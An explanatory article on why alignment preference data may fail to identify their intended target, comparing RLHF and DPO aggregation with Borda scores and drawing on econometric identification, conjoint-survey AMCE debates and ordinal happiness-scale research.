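# When alignment data cannot show what it was collected to measure: past cases and how to audit for them

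## What it means for data to capture a target

Alignment data are records of human judgment that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to behave as people want. Most often, a person reads two responses from an AI system and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, developers estimate something that no rater wrote down, such as how much people value a response on average. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have long made similar estimates from ballots and questionnaires. The estimate can fail, however large the sample, when people with quite different values would have given the same answers.

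The target is the quantity or property that researchers collect data to measure. The data format is what they ask, whom they ask, how often they ask, which answer options they offer, and what they record. The data pipeline is the series of steps from the question to the trained model: choosing items, asking raters, recording and combining their answers, and fitting a model to the result.

### From a click to a trained model

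Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard pipeline for language models, the programs behind chatbots. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers. In the second stage, they collect comparisons. The model writes two responses to a prompt, such as a question about how to sleep better, and a rater reads both and clicks on one. The developers keep the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and they use many such records to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. In the last stage, they train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If that penalty is weak, a small gap between two scores can change the model's behaviour a great deal, so small errors in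 the scores may have large effects.

The single click is a convention. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows interfaces with a tie button, with a thumbs up or down, and with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Lambert adds that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model.

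Getting from clicks to scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit the model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable.

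*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that adding ten points to every score changes none of the predicted clicks, because the formula uses only differences between scores. The scores therefore rank responses without showing whether any of them is good, since two terrible answers can differ by as much as two excellent ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the comparisons must also link all the responses, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their clicks don't determine how a poem's score relates to a recipe's.

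### What the scores rank when raters disagree

The formula assumes that everyone's clicks reflect the same set of scores. Fitting it to people who disagree still produces scores, and what they measure is related to an old voting rule that uses Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

Suppose five raters rank three responses, A, B and C. Three raters put A first, B second and C last. The other two put B first, C second and A last.

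| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, yet B has the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. The reward model will score B highest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank responses exactly as their Borda scores do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the result for RLHF data in which raters differ in ways that nobody recorded. In the example, with every pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that 42% of raters prefer A to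 B, when 60% do.

If the developers had left C out, A would have ranked first. So the order of A and B depends on which other responses are in the pool. Whether that is a defect depends on the target. Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable, which suits a developer looking for a compromise. Critics say the rule rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Real reward models share their parameters across millions of responses, so they follow the Borda order only roughly.

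### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. With 10,000 raters and the same 60% split, the range narrows to about 59% to 61%. This uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, and collecting more answers of the same kind reduces it.

Other problems do not shrink as more answers come in. A data format identifies a target if unlimited data in that format would settle the target's value, given the stated assumptions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, introduced the term with an example from a market. Each period an economist observes one price and one quantity, the point where a demand line and a supply line cross. Both lines shift from period to period by amounts that nobody observes, so the observations form a cloud of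 points. Any downward slope for demand and any upward slope for supply can fit every point in the cloud, given suitable shifts. Koopmans imagined a prankster who adds two-thirds of the true demand equation to one-third of the true supply equation and announces the sum as the demand equation. Every observation satisfies this false equation, and as long as it still slopes downward, no amount of data can show that it is wrong.

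Rainfall data expose the prankster's equation. Suppose rain affects how much farmers supply but not how much people want to buy. An economist who records rainfall can then see supply shift for a reason unrelated to demand, and the resulting prices and quantities trace out the demand line. The prankster's equation fails because it mixes the supply and demand equations and so includes rain, which the demand equation must exclude. More years of price and quantity data alone would not have exposed it. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, draws the general rule from Koopmans: only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease an identification problem.

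### Looking for two worlds with the same data

A practical way to check whether data can capture a target is to look for two states of the world in which the target has different values but the data would be the same. Econometricians call such states observationally equivalent. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent states. One such pair with different target values is therefore enough to show that a data format fails. Showing that a format succeeds takes much more work because it requires ruling out every such pair.

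Suppose sixty people vote for a new road and forty vote against it. If each supporter stands to gain £100 and each opponent to lose £100, the road brings a net gain of £2,000. If the opponents instead live beside the route and stand to lose £500 each, it brings a net loss of £14,000. The vote captures what most voters want, but it does not capture total benefit, because the ballots are identical in both cases. A larger electorate split in the same proportions would not help.

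Political theorists have long worried that votes don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Robert Dahl called this the "Problem of Intensity" in 1956, and Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, object to one-person-one-vote because it gives no extra weight to people with more at stake. Asking voters to rank more options does not solve the problem. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) points out that a ranked ballot looks the same whether a voter's preferences are slight or strong.

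Asking a different question can help. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked 647 Californians how they would vote on four proposals, then had each person divide 100 points among the four according to importance. In one half of the sample, a proposal to make state police check immigration status lost by 129 votes to 125, although its supporters had given it more points in total than its opponents had, which the votes alone would not have shown. But the points show only which proposals matter most to a person, not how much that person cares compared with someone else, because a person who cares deeply about all four proposals and a person who barely cares about any of them each have 100 points to spend.

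### Four kinds of failure

The format of the road vote cannot identify its target, and pairwise comparisons of AI responses can fail in the same way. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical win rates while differing in how much they value the responses on average. Researchers can fix this by asking people for different information, or by arguing for an assumption under which the comparisons do identify the target.

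Sometimes the data do determine a quantity, but the researcher gives it the wrong name. The 70% for response B is a fact about the five raters, but it would be a mistake to call it the average value they place on B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns economists not to read a fitted reward as a measure of welfare unless they can justify that reading separately. The simplest fix is to change the name, though the researcher may then still lack the quantity they wanted.

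A format can also exclude answers that people would have given, or elicit answers from people who have no opinion. A forced choice offers no way to answer "equal", "neither" or "I cannot decide", so a rater who thinks two responses equally good still has to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split may then come from raters who waver, from two settled camps or from people who would rather not have chosen. Answers from people with no opinion, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, are harder to spot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot's routine greeting, which raters must score even though hardly anyone has views about it. They do not think all RLHF data are like this. Where raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views and have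 a fair way to express them, most disagreement is random error and averaging removes it. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably meet those conditions.

In the remaining kind of failure, the target is clear and the answers are real, but the recorded label tracks something else. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) give the example of height as reported on dating websites. Men and women both overstate it, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise figure for the height people claim. Their more serious example is COMPAS, a tool American courts use that is meant to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant. New targets will not help here. The researcher needs a better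 label, or a separate check of how much the label differs from the target.

Misnamed targets and straying labels both damage construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks the concept it is named after. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) distinguishes this from reliability, the consistency of a measure's results. A tape measure missing its first three centimetres is reliable but always wrong. The idea of construct validity comes from psychology and education, and AI researchers have recently applied it to their own tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks to see how well the benchmarks measure what they are named after.

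### What "cannot" depends on

Lewbel (2018) argues in *The Identification Zoo* that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arise. This holds even for a randomised experiment, where researchers routinely assume that participants do not affect one another and that nobody drops out for reasons related to the result.

Assumptions can make a format more informative about its target. In the road example, if everyone's stake lies between £100 and £140, the sixty supporters gain at least £6,000 in total and the forty opponents lose at most £5,600, so the road must do more good than harm. The net benefit could still be anything from £400 to £4,400. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data rule out some values of the target but leave a range. If stakes could exceed £150, the vote would no longer show even whether the road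 does more good than harm.

In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry formula converts raters' choices into scores by assuming that all raters share the same scores and that each rater's choices vary as the formula describes. Under that assumption, if 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score is one point higher. But it might be that 73% of raters would choose A every time and 27% would choose B every time. If a large group of raters each answer once, the data look the same in both cases, so the one-point gap comes from the assumption.

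Data can sometimes contradict an assumption. In the earlier example with three responses, the fitted scores implied 42% where the true figure was 60%, and enough comparisons would reveal that mismatch. However, the fitting procedure does not flag it. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores matches the data, the procedure returns the closest match, giving most weight to the pairs that raters compared most often. With only two responses there is no mismatch, because some gap in scores will reproduce any split short of unanimity.

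The claim that a format cannot capture a target therefore depends on particular assumptions about how people answer. A defender of the format can accept the two-worlds example and still argue that one of the worlds is too far-fetched to matter, as £500 losses would be if the road ran through empty fields. The defender would need evidence from outside the ballots to support that argument.

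## Naming the quantity: candidate-choice surveys and happiness scales

The first check on a data pipeline, which needs no data, is to write one formula for the target and another for what the analysis computes, then compare the two. A mismatch is easy to miss when both are described in ordinary words. For example, "People prefer A" could mean that most people would choose A over B, or that A wins a larger share of its comparisons with everything else than B does. The five-rater example in the previous section showed that these two meanings can favor different responses.

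Political scientists and economists have each argued at length over a case of this kind. Political scientists disagree about what to call a well-defined quantity that researchers compute from surveys about election candidates. Economists disagree about average happiness, where the name is clear enough but the formula requires numbers that people's answers do not supply.

### What a conjoint experiment computes

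In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two invented profiles, such as candidates for office, and ask a person to choose one. A computer picks each candidate's age, sex, party and other attributes at random. Each person usually makes several choices. The method first spread in marketing. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) puts the method's use at about 14,000 surveys a year.

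Political scientists usually summarise the results with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a given attribute, such as being a woman, it is

AMCE = average of [Y(with the attribute) − Y(without it)]

where Y is 1 if a voter chooses the candidate and 0 if not. The average runs over all voters, over everything else about the candidate, and over all the opponents the computer might have picked. Nobody sees the same contest both ways. But because the attributes are random, researchers can estimate the AMCE by simple subtraction: the share of choices won by candidates with the attribute, minus the share won by candidates without it. If the AMCE of being a man rather than a woman is −2 points, the average candidate would get two points less of the vote as a man.

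The opponent is drawn from the whole pool, so a woman may face another woman. The AMCE is therefore not the rate at which women beat men, although some researchers have read it that way. Drawing opponents this way also limits how large the AMCE can be. Ganter shows in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that an attribute with two equally common levels can't have an AMCE above 50 percentage points, even if voters care about nothing else, while one with four levels can reach 75. Ranking attributes by their AMCEs may therefore partly rank them by how many levels the researchers gave them.

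The term "AMCE" covers more than one formula. Clayton and colleagues also use it for comparisons between kinds of contest. In one of their examples, the AMCE is an incumbent's vote share against a newcomer minus the share the same party's candidate would get if the seat were open.

### A promise that wins votes and that most voters dislike

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an attribute can have a positive AMCE even when a majority of voters prefer the opposite. Researchers often describe a positive AMCE by saying that voters prefer the attribute.

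*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2022) describes three types of voter that illustrate this. Candidates differ in three yes-or-no attributes, A, B and C, so there are eight possible candidates. Let A be, for example, a promise to reopen a railway station, B experience in office, and C membership of the governing party.

- Commuters rank every candidate who promises the station above every candidate who doesn't. They use experience to separate candidates who are level on the station, and then party, with a mild liking for the government.
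- Government supporters look at party first and experience second. If two candidates are still level, they choose the one who does not promise the station.
- Opposition supporters do the same, except that they want candidates from outside the governing party.

Suppose there are equal numbers of each type, and that the computer picks all eight candidates equally often.

| Voters | Average rank of candidates who promise the station | Average rank of the others | Effect of the promise on the chance of this voter's vote |
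|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 2.5 | 6.5 | +50 points |
| Government supporters | 5 | 4 | −12.5 points |
| Opposition supporters | 5 | 4 | −12.5 points |
| All voters | | | +8.3 points |

The last column is calculated from the ranks. A voter's first choice beats seven of the eight possible opponents, the second choice beats six, and so on, so moving up one place adds one-eighth, or 12.5 points. The promise raises a candidate by four places among commuters and lowers the candidate by one among everyone else. The average of +50, −12.5 and −12.5 is +8.3, so the AMCE is positive even though two-thirds of voters would rather the candidate had not made the promise.

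A candidate's Borda score is the number, rather than the share, of opponents the candidate beats. The AMCE is therefore proportional to the difference in average Borda score between candidates with the attribute and candidates without it. Abramson and colleagues proved this for independent attributes whose levels are equally common. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to any mix of attributes, provided the computer picks the two candidates in each pair independently. When raters disagree, the best-fitting reward scores also follow the Borda rule.

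These voters also show how many different quantities can hide behind the word "prefer".

| Quantity | Value for the station promise |
|---|---|
| Effect on average vote share (the AMCE) | +8.3 points |
| Effect on the chance of winning a majority against a random opponent | +12.5 points |
| Share of voters who like the promise, other things equal | 33% |
| Contests won against an otherwise identical candidate | 0 of 4 |

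There are sixteen possible contests between a candidate who promises the station and one who doesn't. The candidate who promises it wins ten of them, but loses all four in which the candidates are otherwise identical. Those four are the only contests in which all of the two-thirds of voters who dislike the promise vote on it. In the other twelve, at least some of those voters choose on party or experience before considering the promise.

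The AMCE also depends on what else the researchers chose to vary. With the same voters holding the same opinions, the AMCE of the station promise would have been zero if the survey had left out party, and −16.7 points if it had also left out experience. A complete formula for the AMCE must therefore list the other attributes and how often each level appears. The Borda order of AI responses similarly depends on which responses are in the pool.

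### Which question researchers meant to ask

Bansak and colleagues accept the proof but reject the conclusion that the AMCE is of little use. They argue that voters choose between whole candidates, and almost never between two who differ in only one respect. If every voter preferred a candidate who shares their handedness, other things equal, a huge majority would prefer right-handed candidates, because most people are right-handed. That majority might be larger than the one for any policy. But handedness would decide hardly anyone's vote, so its AMCE would be close to zero. For explaining election results, that near-zero AMCE is more useful than the size of the majority.

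They show that, whatever voters' preferences are, the AMCE equals an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share in an election with the same mix of voters and candidates as the survey. They also reviewed 82 articles on voting published in four journals between 2015 and 2019, and found that 87% studied vote shares or the individual choices behind them. They add that medical researchers accept the same kind of average. A drug that saves a few lives can have a positive average effect on health even if most patients get only mild side effects.

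Ganter objects that most people who run conjoint experiments are asking about preferences instead. Ganter classified 52 of 61 conjoint articles in six leading political science journals as being about people's preferences. The other nine were mixed, with a broader interest in who wins elections but specific questions about preferences. None was purely about the outcome of a selection process such as an election. All but two of the 61 relied on the AMCE or a closely related quantity. One of the mixed studies, by Carnes and Lupu, starts from the fact that lawmakers are much richer than the people who elect them, and asks whether voters prefer affluent politicians.

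The two reviews don't contradict each other, because they counted different things. Bansak and colleagues looked at research on voting in general, most of which did not use conjoint experiments, and Ganter looked at studies that did. Ganter's sample is more relevant to whether researchers misname the AMCE. It includes studies of immigration, housing and peace agreements, where there may be no election for a vote share to describe. Still, Ganter had to judge what each author meant, and an author who wrote that voters "prefer" something might have been content with an average effect on choices. The station promise example shows that the two readings can conflict, but neither review shows how often they do in published studies.

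Ganter proposes replacing the measure with the average component preference, which drops contests in which both candidates have the same level of the attribute. For an attribute with two equally common levels, it is the average vote share of candidates with one level against candidates with the other, minus 50%. Promise-makers average 58.3% against non-promisers, so the new measure is +8.3 points, which still favors promise-makers even though the majority prefers non-promisers. It removes the ceiling set by the number of levels, but, as Bansak and colleagues point out, it still combines the direction and strength of people's preferences.

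Measuring the majority's view of an attribute takes different data, because random pairs of candidates rarely differ in that attribute alone. With eight yes-or-no attributes, this happens once in 256 pairs, so a thousand people making 20 choices each would produce only about 78 such pairs. Bansak and colleagues suggest asking people directly whether they like the attribute. They also advise reporting an AMCE as an effect on expected vote share or, where there is no election, as an effect on the chance that people choose a profile. The same care applies to the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare, which also reported AMCEs.

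An estimate can be biased even when the quantity is named correctly. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies and found that people who saw the same pair twice, moments apart, made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, that rate implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. Such errors would shrink every AMCE to about 71% of its true size, so the +8.3 for the station promise would appear as +5.9. If people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, the bias can run in either direction, and Clayton and colleagues warn that correcting for it sometimes changes an effect's sign.

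### Average happiness without a unit

Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked people in the United States whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers use answers like these to compare the average happiness of men and women, rich and poor countries, or one decade and the next. Calculating an average means adding up everyone's happiness and dividing by the number of people. This requires an amount of happiness for each person, but the answers only put people in order.

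A common solution is to score the answers 0, 1 and 2. That assumes the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Take two imaginary towns:

| Town | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 0, 1, 2 | Average with scores 0, 1.2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Y | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.14 |

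With equal steps, Y is the happier town. If the first step is somewhat larger than the second, X is. The reason is that Y has 20 points more people above the second step and 15 points fewer above the first:

Y's average − X's average = 0.20 × (second step) − 0.15 × (first step)

The order reverses once the first step is more than a third larger than the second. If Y had been ahead at both steps, no choice of scores could have reversed the order.

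Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that the problem goes deeper, because people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. Many economists allow for this by treating happiness as a continuous quantity, usually with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and each answer as a range of it. Bond and Lang (2014) give a striking example in an early version of the article:

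| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A comes out ahead whatever scores a researcher gives the three answers. If happiness instead follows a normal curve in each group, with the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1 for both, then only one curve fits each group. The averages are −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B, so B is happier. Group A has fewer people in the middle range, so its curve must be wider. Since more than half of each group lies below 0, widening the curve lowers the average.

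The normal curve is an assumption, and assuming a different curve can reverse the answer again. Bond and Lang's general result concerns any two groups whose happiness follows curves of the same standard shape with different spreads. Such curves always cross, so one group has more people at both extremes. A researcher can reverse the order of the averages by stretching the scale enough at one end, which gives the people there more weight. Stretching changes nobody's answer, because it keeps everyone in the same order and moves the boundaries between answers along with them. Under the normal assumption, the ranking survives any stretching only when the two spreads are exactly equal, which a finite sample can never establish.

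The conditions are stricter still without any assumption about the shape of the happiness distribution. For a three-answer question, Bond and Lang (2018, empirical appendix) say that group A is certainly happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. They re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None met these conditions, and all nine could be reversed.

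One of these findings is the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. Within a country, richer people tend to be happier, but countries do not seem to become happier as they grow richer. In American data from 1973 to 2006, Bond and Lang found that as national income rose, average happiness fell slightly and its spread narrowed, assuming happiness is normally distributed. If differences among the unhappiest people are larger than the normal curve implies, having fewer people at the bottom raises the average by more. If those differences are large enough, average happiness rises with income.

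Bond and Lang measured how much stretching this takes with a number c, which is zero for a normal curve and higher for more lopsided distributions. The relationship changed sign at c = 0.68, which by their estimates is less lopsided than American incomes (1.29). The positive relationship became statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when c reached 2.25, which is more lopsided than American wealth (1.68). The survey data are not enough to determine which of these shapes happiness has.

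### How people space the answers

Bond and Lang showed that reversals exist. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) examined how concerning these reversals are. They asked people how they had used the scale, then re-estimated more than 40,000 published and unpublished results under different spacings between the scale's points.

In their main experiment, 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then placed a slider for each number on a line, so that the distances matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer, and a practice task tested whether people understood. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised each person's spacing with an index, C:

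C = (standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers) / (largest standard deviation possible)

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Scores of 0, 1.2 and 2 have a C of 0.2, and the order of the two towns above reverses once C passes about 0.14.

Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur also estimated C without sliders. In one method, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which gave a C of 0.14. Most of the alternative estimates fell between 0.12 and 0.17, although one based on weight reached 0.24. Based on these results, they treat values up to about 0.2 as plausible.

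Even a minute after using a scale, people may describe a tidier method than the one they used, so the height and weight comparisons are useful. The slider averages also overstate how uneven the population's scale is as a whole, because gaps that are wide for one person and narrow for another partly cancel when researchers average the spacings.

The experiment does less to address the concern that some groups use the scale differently from others. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that background characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in C. Bond and Lang had tested whether groups set the same boundaries between answers, and rejected that hypothesis in every case they could test. Their tests assume that happiness follows a normal or stretched normal curve, so a rejection could also occur because the true distribution has a different shape. With large samples, even small differences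 in the boundaries would lead to rejection.

### Possible reversals and likely ones

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. Each coefficient is an estimate of how wellbeing changes with something such as income or marriage when other recorded factors stay the same. For each one, they searched for the least uneven spacing that would change its sign.

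If any spacing is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. With C limited to the plausible range, the figure falls to about 25%. Most of these coefficients belong to background variables that the original papers never printed, and nobody had drawn conclusions from them. Plausible spacings reversed almost none of the results that papers relied on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

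The 25% counts the coefficients for which at least one plausible spacing would reverse the sign. It came from a search for the most damaging spacing, so it does not estimate how many signs are wrong. In the example of the two towns, steps of 1.2 and 0.8 put X ahead. Steps of 0.8 and 1.2 are just as uneven, with the same C of 0.2, but they widen Y's lead from 0.05 to 0.12. Someone who knows only that people's spacing is about this uneven cannot say which town is happier. To call a reversal likely, they would need evidence that people stretch the part of the scale that produces it.

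The search also covers only the spacing of the answers, not Bond and Lang's further point about differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur have more limited evidence on that point. They asked about life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and one with separate categories, and the two gave nearly identical coefficients. This makes the reversal in the example of groups A and B look less worrying for an 11-point scale, but a three-answer question leaves much more room for differences within each answer.

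Results lost statistical significance more easily than they changed sign. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance at the 5% level under some plausible spacing. Of the results with p-values below 0.001, 95% remained significant at the 5% level under any spacing at all. Signs were less likely to reverse in studies based on natural experiments, where an outside event such as a policy reform changes people's circumstances.

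Results in happiness research are no easier to reverse than those in related fields. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced another 23,104 coefficients from 16 papers that used similar scales for other subjects. Allowing any spacing between answers could reverse 58% of the signs for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing papers in the same five journals. However, the plausible range for C comes from a question about life satisfaction, and people may space their answers about trust differently.

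### Why the sizes are less secure

The direction of an effect on happiness can be the same however the answers on the scale are spaced, even when its relative size depends on the spacing. Suppose that on a three-answer scale, unemployment lowers the share of people above the lowest answer by six percentage points and the share giving the highest answer by two, while a pay rise increases both shares by two points. Unemployment is then bad and the pay rise good on any spacing. If the two steps between answers are equal, unemployment does twice as much harm as the pay rise does good. If the lower step is 1.2 and the upper 0.8, the ratio is 2.2, and if these sizes are swapped, it is 1.8. The ratio changes because unemployment mainly affects the lower step, while the pay rise affects both equally.

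Economists use ratios of this kind to put a price on an event, dividing its effect by the effect of income, and governments have begun to use wellbeing data to appraise policies. Across nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the average ratio of the two coefficients could be anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible spacings.

They also worked through an example with 1.2 million American survey responses. With equal spacing between answers, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year in extra income to offset the loss of wellbeing from unemployment. With C of up to 0.2, the figure could range from about $186,000 to $312,000. In the same data, no choice of spacing could reverse the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives. A larger survey would not narrow the range, because the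 uncertainty comes from not knowing how people space their answers.

Some researchers compare medians instead. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that stretching a scale cannot change which of two groups has the happier median person, since it leaves everyone in the same order. But on a three-answer question, the median person often gives the same answer in both groups, as in towns X and Y, where both are "pretty happy". Others, such as Liu and Netzer, also use the time people take to answer, on the theory that someone whose happiness is well inside a category answers faster than someone near its edge. If so, response times help to show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

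## Testing whether different populations give the same data: anonymous comparisons of AI responses

Once the target has a formula, the next check is to look for two populations that differ on the target but would produce the same data. Suppose the target in RLHF is the average value people place on each response. Developers typically pool comparisons from many raters without recording who made each one, and each person may contribute as little as one choice.

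### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by five times the gap between that person's values for the two. The multiplier of 5, called the sharpness, sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. With the largest possible gap, 1.0, they pick it 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 0.3 they pick it 81.8% of the time, and with a gap of 0.06, 57.4%.

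In population one, 70% of people value A 0.3 more than B, and the other 30% value B 1.0 more than A. In population two, everyone values A 0.06 more than B.

| | Divided population | United population |
|---|---|---|
| People who value A more | 70%, by 0.3 | 100%, by 0.06 |
| People who value B more | 30%, by 1.0 | None |
| Comparisons A wins | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Average value of A minus average value of B | −0.09 | +0.06 |

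In the divided population, A wins 0.7 × 81.8% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 57.4% of comparisons, but the average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.09, which puts B ahead. A developer who sees only the pooled answers cannot tell which population they came from, even with a million more raters. The reward model will score A above B in both cases.

Many other populations would give the same win rate. With values between 0 and 1 and a sharpness of 5, a win rate of 57.4% is compatible with any average gap from about 0.09 in B's favour to 0.33 in A's favour. If A wins more than about 63.3% of comparisons, B can't be ahead on average in any population that meets these assumptions. At a sharpness of 10, that cutoff rises to about 74%. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the sharpness either, because a united population with a gap of 0.03 and a sharpness of 10 would also give 57.4%.

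### Why strong preferences count for too little

The win rate is misleading because a person's chance of picking A levels off as their preference for A grows. In the divided population, each B supporter's chance of picking B is 49 percentage points above 50%, and each A supporter's chance of picking A is 32 points above 50%. Each B supporter's preference is more than three times as strong as each A supporter's, but it affects the win rate only about one and a half times as much. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) similarly finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

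The effect is easiest to see in Borda scores, which determine the order of the fitted scores when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that a response's Borda score can be calculated by replacing each person's value for it with its percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses, then averaging the percentiles. A person's favorite response therefore gets the same percentile whether it would transform their life or they only slightly prefer it to the rest. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons pooled in this way, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

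The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives a minority of information they may need to afford college.

The same paper gives conditions under which the problem disappears. Suppose each person's value for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then, apart from some unusual distributions, the fitted scores rank responses by their average values. With only two responses, the win rate falls on the correct side of 50% if the gaps between each person's values for them are spread symmetrically around the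 average gap. The divided population breaks this condition because the majority has a mild preference and the minority has a strong preference for the other response. Such lopsided disagreement is plausibly uncommon for, say, two explanations of photosynthesis, but that is less plausible for advice that matters a great deal to a few people.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and prove that it too follows the Borda order. In one of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries:

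| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With a sharpness of 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so DPO favours it even though it has the lowest average value.

DPO's order, like any Borda order, also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. In another of their examples, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of the same size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, and DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. If that share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest, even though neither group's values have changed.

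These are errors only if average value is the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores does not change how the responses rank by average. People's choices cannot reveal such a constant, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off person, so choices cannot determine which response a rule based on the worst-off would pick. Their argument does not settle how to compare how strongly two people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* adds that giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

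### What a good fit shows

Unlimited anonymous comparisons determine the win rate of every pair of responses that raters compared. Pukdee and colleagues ask when a single set of scores can reproduce these win rates. They prove that it can whenever the win rates could have come from drawing the winning response from one source and the losing response, independently, from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of a ratio: how often the winning source produces it, divided by how often the losing source does.

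So a perfect fit is weak evidence that the scores measure value. A developer could take responses from a strong model, label them all as winners, and pair them at random with responses from a weak model. The Bradley–Terry formula could fit this dataset exactly even though nobody had judged any responses. The scores would measure how typical each response is of the strong model.

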